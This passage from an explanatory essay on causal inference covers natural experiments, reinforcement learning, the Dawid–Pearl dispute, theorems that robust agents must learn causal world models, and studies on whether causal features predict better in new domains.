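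Delay reduces the value of an experiment even when it is safe and affordable. If a job-training programme takes ten years to show its full effect on earnings, a trial can't help the people who need a decision now. The kidney-stone trial would also be pointless if a new operation were about to replace both treatments, because it would take about 55 later patients to make up for the cure lost by running it.

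The system may also change while the experiment is running or soon after it ends. The users and competitors in an advertising auction change from month to month, so the results of last year's trial may no longer apply. Eberhardt and colleagues warn that their counts don't apply to data that mix systems with different graphs, however large the sample.

People who can't run an experiment can sometimes find one that happened by accident. For example, the sex of a family's first two children is close to random, and when a database fails, engineers can see what else slows down. An analyst still has to argue that the accident affected the outcome only through the variable of interest, which is another assumption that certain arrows are missing from the graph.

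## Can an automated decision-maker do without a causal graph?

A hospital that randomises 500 kidney-stone patients between treatments A and B can usually find the better one without knowing what Z is. Many automated systems also learn by trying actions and recording the results, without anyone drawing a causal graph. This works well for some decisions, but a system that has to cope with many kinds of change may still need a causal model. Several recent theorems give conditions under which such a system must have learned one.

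### Learning from one's own actions

Reinforcement learning is a standard method for making a sequence of decisions. The system estimates the long-run result of each action in each situation and corrects the estimate after every try. Suppose a traffic-light controller estimates that holding a green light leads to 50 minutes of waiting in total. It holds the light, records 4 minutes of waiting, and reaches a situation where it estimates another 36 minutes. These add up to 40 minutes, so the controller lowers its original estimate part of the way, perhaps to 49. With enough tries, the system can learn which action is best without learning why it is best.

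The method avoids confounding because the controller chose the actions itself. Kern and colleagues note that this often makes the effects identifiable without further assumptions, although events the controller can't observe cause difficulties. Suppose Z is stone size and a computer gives treatment A to 25% of patients with small stones and 75% of those with large ones. A's raw cure rate would be 78.2%, because most of its patients have large stones, which are harder to cure. If the computer logs the probabilities it used, an analyst can count each small-stone patient on A four times (1/0.25) and each large-stone patient on A 1.33 times (1/0.75). A's cure rate is then 83.3%, the same as the adjustment formula gives. The weights come from the log, so the analyst doesn't need a graph.

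The graph matters again when a system learns from other people's choices. A program trained on the hospital's 700 old records would recommend B if its only input were the treatment, and A if Z were also an input. Whoever chooses the program's inputs is therefore choosing an adjustment set.

Some decisions need only a prediction. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain, so a good forecast is enough to decide whether to take one. Kern and colleagues give hospital discharge as a similar case, because the decision typically doesn't change the course of the disease. This still assumes that the causal graph has no arrow from discharge to the course of the disease, which would be wrong for a patient who gets treatment on the ward that isn't available at home.

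### Dawid's alternative to arrows

*Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2020) treats causal inference as a way to help someone make a decision. The decision-maker needs a probability distribution of the outcome for each action, and picks the action with the lowest expected loss. In Dawid's example, a woman with a headache is deciding whether to take two aspirins. If she expects the headache to last 30 minutes with aspirin and 50 without (invented figures), she should take them. She doesn't need to know what causes headaches, or whether people who recover quickly with aspirin would also have recovered quickly without it.

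Ideally, she would get the two distributions from people like her with headaches like hers, some of whom took aspirin and some of whom didn't. Dawid calls such people exchangeable, which roughly means she has no reason to expect one of them to respond differently from another to the same treatment. They would not be exchangeable with her if her headache were unusually severe.

More often, the data come from people who chose their own treatment. Dawid then uses F, the variable from the job-training example that marks whether people chose for themselves or somebody else decided for them. F has no probability distribution, because it only labels the circumstances. The causal assumptions state what stays the same whatever F is. If Z is stone size, two are enough:

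- The mix of stone sizes is the same whether doctors choose as usual or a policy imposes one treatment (Z is independent of F).
- Among patients with the same treatment and stone size, the cure rate is also the same (Y is independent of F given X and Z).

Together, these assumptions let the hospital use the adjustment formula on its old records without drawing a causal graph. If Z is blood pressure, the first assumption fails because the treatment changes Z. The hospital would instead assume that the cure rate on a given treatment doesn't depend on how patients came to get it, and would use the raw rates. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013) extends this approach to sequences of actions.

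Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, replies that judging these assumptions already requires causal knowledge. The kidney-stone table fits either set of assumptions, and we choose the first because treatments don't change the size a stone had beforehand. Pearl thinks people store such knowledge as a picture of which variables respond to which, then translate it into independences. If so, the graph comes first and F is redundant. He also finds arrows easier to check. After 37 years of working with Dawid's notation, he still can't be sure he hasn't left a symbol out of four independence statements by looking at them.

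Dawid (2022) replies that he starts with a graph that already contains F and its causal assumptions, and that he never meant to add F to a graph that only summarises data. He thinks Pearl's graphs carry the same assumptions without showing them, so he and Pearl essentially agree about where an analysis should start. Dawid prefers to show F because people may not examine an assumption they can't see. Showing F also lets him leave out interventions that make no sense.

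Pearl and Dawid still disagree about SCMs. Pearl objects that users of Dawid's framework can't answer questions about individuals, such as whether a treatment caused a particular death. Dawid thinks the answers people get from SCMs are ambiguous, and wants users to justify the assumption that an intervention replaces one equation with a constant.

For a system that only chooses actions, the dispute is mostly about notation. A programmer could store Dawid's two assumptions instead of Pearl's arrows, but either way somebody has to know that the treatment doesn't affect Z.

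*Causality* (Schenone, 2017) shows how a graph can be implicit in a decision-maker's preferences. The decision-maker can intervene on some variables and then bet on the others. Schenone defines X as a cause of Y if changing X by intervention, while holding all the other variables fixed, changes the decision-maker's beliefs about Y. If the preferences satisfy certain axioms, exactly one DAG represents them, so the decision-maker acts as if following that graph, even if nobody has drawn it. But the graph describes the decision-maker's beliefs, which may be wrong.

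### When good decisions require a causal model

A stronger result links a system's performance to the true graph. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that observes some variables in its environment, makes a decision, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Local interventions then change the environment. Each alters a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as setting it to a fixed value, adding a constant, or turning every yes into a no. The theorem also includes random mixtures of these interventions.

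The agent knows which change has occurred and can adapt its policy. The main condition is that its regret is at most δ for every change σ in this large set:

best expected utility under σ − agent's expected utility under σ ≤ δ

If δ is zero, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables that affect the utility, directly or indirectly. If δ is small, they determine an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to δ. This holds however the agent was built or trained. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

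The theorem also requires that the decision does not affect the utility through any other variable, that no single policy is best in every possible environment, and that each variable has finitely many values. It excludes some finely tuned environments, in which a variable's effects cancel out and never change the best decision.

### Reading the model from the choices

The proof finds the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a system decides whether to ship batches of food or throw them away. It can't see whether a batch has spoiled. Shipping a good batch earns 1, shipping a spoiled one loses 1, and throwing a batch away earns 0. If the cooling fails, 80% of batches spoil. An observer who knows the payoffs but not the 80% figure can work it out from the system's choices.

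The observer tells the system that the cooling will be off with probability q, and that otherwise a preservative will keep every batch good. The expected gain from shipping is

q × (0.2 − 0.8) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − 1.6q

This is zero when q = 0.625, so a perfect system ships batches when q is below that value and throws them away when q is above it. In general, if a share p of batches spoils when the cooling is off, the system switches at q = 1/(2p). The observer sees it switch at 0.625 and calculates that p = 0.8.

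Suppose a similar test with the cooling on gives a spoilage rate of 10%. The observer then knows that cooling affects spoilage, and by how much. With more variables, the same procedure recovers the rest of the graph, including arrows between variables that neither the agent nor the observer sees.

An imperfect system whose regret can be as high as 0.05 might switch anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, so the observer could conclude only that between 76% and 84% of batches spoil. That range is still enough to show that cooling affects spoilage. But if turning off the cooling raised spoilage by only one percentage point, the observer might miss the arrow from cooling to spoilage.

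Richens and Everitt find the result surprising because an observer who sees only the agent's decisions can recover the causal relations among all the other variables that matter to the utility. It may seem obvious, though, that an agent which responds correctly to every intervention knows their effects.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't require anyone to write down a graph in advance. The food system could be a neural network that learned everything from experience. The theorem also doesn't show that such a system would be easy to build, or even possible. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data can't determine the causal model, no training method can produce an agent this robust. For example, a classifier that had to stay accurate under every change to its inputs and labels would need to know whether the inputs cause the labels or the labels cause the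 inputs. As in the example of training and employment, the joint distribution can't determine this without further assumptions.

An agent that faces fewer kinds of change can use a less complete model. If the cooling never changes, the food system needs only the overall spoilage rate. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. To make good decisions there without retraining, the doctor has to know how that treatment affects diseases and symptoms, which a doctor who never leaves the first ward doesn't need to know.

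The original theorem also doesn't cover actions that work through other variables, such as a treatment that helps patients by lowering their blood pressure. It therefore excludes most medical treatments and most uses of reinforcement learning. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to sequential decisions of this kind in 2025.

### Many goals in one environment

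Richens and Everitt's agent pursues one goal in many environments, while *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that pursues many goals in one environment. The paper shows that this agent must have learned how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The result assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent can see all of it.

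Each goal is a series of up to n steps. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer can then use its choices to estimate the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 if n is 50 and 0.024 if n is 1,000. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001 and n is 50, the error could be almost seven times P. An agent can therefore do well on long tasks without learning how likely a rare accident is.

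Suppose a robot will try a stiff door 100 times and can choose between two goals, opening it at most k times or opening it more than k times. If the door opens on about 70% of tries, a good robot will choose "more than k" when k is well below 70 and "at most k" when k is well above 70. As before, the observer looks for the point where the robot switches, and can estimate the 70% from that value of k.

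In tests on a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The recovered models were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

An agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need to contain such a model. Richens and colleagues prove that it may be impossible to learn anything about the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if they are perfect. Similarly, to choose a treatment for its next patient, the hospital needs to know which treatment is better but not the cure rates.

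Handling many goals also takes less causal knowledge than handling many environments. If two variables change in the same time step, an agent can plan perfectly by knowing how they change together, without knowing which causes the other. It would need to know the direction of causation if somebody started intervening on one of them.

Several papers have since relaxed the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces the worst-case limit on regret with an average and lets agents choose at random. Low average regret still implies approximate knowledge of what each action will do, but not of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Knowing what would have happened requires an explicit SCM, including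 its noise.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* notes that the earlier theorems are limited because they give the agent a label for its task or environment. The observer finds the model by changing this label and watching the policy change. Real agents often have to work out for themselves that something has changed, so the paper studies what an agent must remember without a label.

Richens and colleagues also caution that their theorem shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. An overseer could in principle recover a model from the policy, but doing so could take a great many questions.

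### Do causal features predict better in new places?

If causal relationships are more stable than other associations, a model that uses only the causes of an outcome should keep more of its accuracy when used in a new place or population. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covered several groups or places, called domains. Nastl and Hardt trained models on some domains and tested them on others.

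They used published research and expert advice to sort the features. A feature counted as causal only if it almost certainly affected the outcome and it was hard to argue that the outcome affected it. A broader "arguably causal" set also included features that plausibly affected the outcome. For predicting diabetes, four of the 25 features were causal, including education and past smoking. The broader set had 17 features, including those four and others such as obesity and diet. Another six features, such as high blood pressure, were probably effects of diabetes.

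In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in both old and new domains, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, their accuracy also fell significantly less in new domains than that of models that used only causal features. Accuracy fell less with causal features in only one task, where the model predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone. In the five tasks whose features included effects of the outcome, adding these effects to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains.

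Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random sets of features for each task, in case they had misclassified some. Only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, had any sets that did better than using all the features. All of those sets left out the skill being tested, which is almost certainly a cause.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) object in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the datasets didn't meet the conditions under which causal features should help. In the three tasks with the largest gaps, many supposedly causal features, such as birthplace in the income data, had a different relationship with the outcome in the new domain, while the relationship was stable for many non-causal features. Either Nastl and Hardt had misclassified some features or there were hidden confounders.

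They illustrate the point with simulated data, for which a simple version is

y = x + s·r + noise

where x, r and the noise are independent with variance 1. The models train with s = 1. If s stays at 1, a model that uses both x and r has a mean squared error of 1, while one that uses only x has an error of 2. If s changes to −1, the errors are 5 and 2, so the simpler model wins. Machlanski and colleagues call x the causal feature and r non-causal. But if the equation were part of an SCM, both would be causes of y, so the example really shows the value of stable features, whether or not they are causal.

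Salaudeen and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that a dataset is a useful test only if the non-causal associations reverse or become much weaker in the new domain.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*, point to hidden confounders that vary between domains. Suppose poverty affects both diet and diabetes, and one region is poorer than another. The relationship between diet and diabetes will then differ between the regions, even though diet is a cause of diabetes. A feature that indicates poverty, such as type of insurance, can therefore improve predictions of diabetes without affecting it. An earlier version, *When Shift Happens* (2025), reports a proof that predicting well under such changes requires relationships specific to each domain, not only those that hold everywhere.

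Reddy and colleagues' results also suggest that the original gap arose partly because the list of causal features was so strict. Boosted decision trees were 69.9% accurate in new domains with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal features and 77.0% with all features. A simple neural network did slightly better with the arguably causal features (73.8%) than with all features (73.3%).

Nastl and Hardt accept that their findings don't contradict the theory, but think its assumptions rarely hold in data like theirs. They argue that supporters of causal methods now need to produce real datasets on which these methods do better, and mention a few candidates, including predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital. Until there is more such evidence, a team that only wants accurate predictions from ordinary tables has little reason to drop non-causal features.

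### Why a good predictor can be a bad guide

These results don't show that a decision-maker can ignore causes. High blood pressure helps predict diabetes partly because diabetes raises blood pressure, so a clinic looking for undiagnosed diabetics should use blood pressure as a predictor. But if the clinic lowered patients' blood pressure to cure their diabetes, it would be choosing a worse treatment because it mistook an effect of the disease for a cause.

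The most accurate prediction can also be the same for every action. In the kidney-stone table, more than half the patients in every group recovered. The most accurate prediction from treatment and Z is therefore "cured" for everybody, which is right for 562 of the 700 patients, or 80%. This prediction is equally accurate whether Z is stone size or blood pressure, and it gives no reason to choose one treatment over the other. A randomised trial could identify the better treatment without improving the prediction.

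Nastl and Hardt's results don't conflict with Richens and Everitt's theorem either. The theorem concerns agents that do well under a very large set of changes, including extreme ones, while the 16 datasets contain only the differences that happened to exist between their domains. The theorem also doesn't imply that an agent should ignore non-causal features. An agent with a causal model of diabetes would still use high blood pressure as evidence of the disease, but would also know when to stop relying on it, for example after every patient had started taking blood-pressure drugs.

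### Which decisions need an explicit graph?

A website can choose between two page layouts without a causal graph. It can show each layout to half its visitors, count the sales, and switch back if the new layout does worse. The decision recurs thousands of times, mistakes are easy to reverse, and the results arrive quickly. As long as visitors' habits don't change much, the test shows directly which layout sells more. Adding a graph might do harm. Kern and colleagues warn that a marketing system built on the false assumption that every confounder is accounted for may attribute sales to a promotion when they were due to the season.

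Trial and error is much less useful for an action that nobody has tried. A traffic-light controller may have learned from millions of light changes, but it has no record of what happens when the city closes a bridge. To predict that, somebody has to specify which relationships will change and which will stay the same, such as how drivers choose between routes of different lengths. A graph is a convenient way to write this down. Dawid's independences could also express it, but somebody would have to work out which ones hold when the bridge is closed.

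When experiments are impossible or too slow, a hospital that has only its old records must choose which variables to adjust for. A written causal graph at least lets a surgeon see what that choice assumes.

A duty to explain decisions is another reason to write the graph down. In principle, an observer could infer a capable agent's causal model from its choices, but might first have to test the agent in thousands of artificial situations. If the graph is written down, a regulator can read it before the system treats anyone and ask, for example, why there is no arrow from the surgeon's experience to the cure.

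A decision can also move from one group to the other. A hospital may need no graph to use a treatment rule it has tested on its own patients. Before another hospital with different surgeons adopts the rule, it has to run its own trial or explain why the difference doesn't matter.
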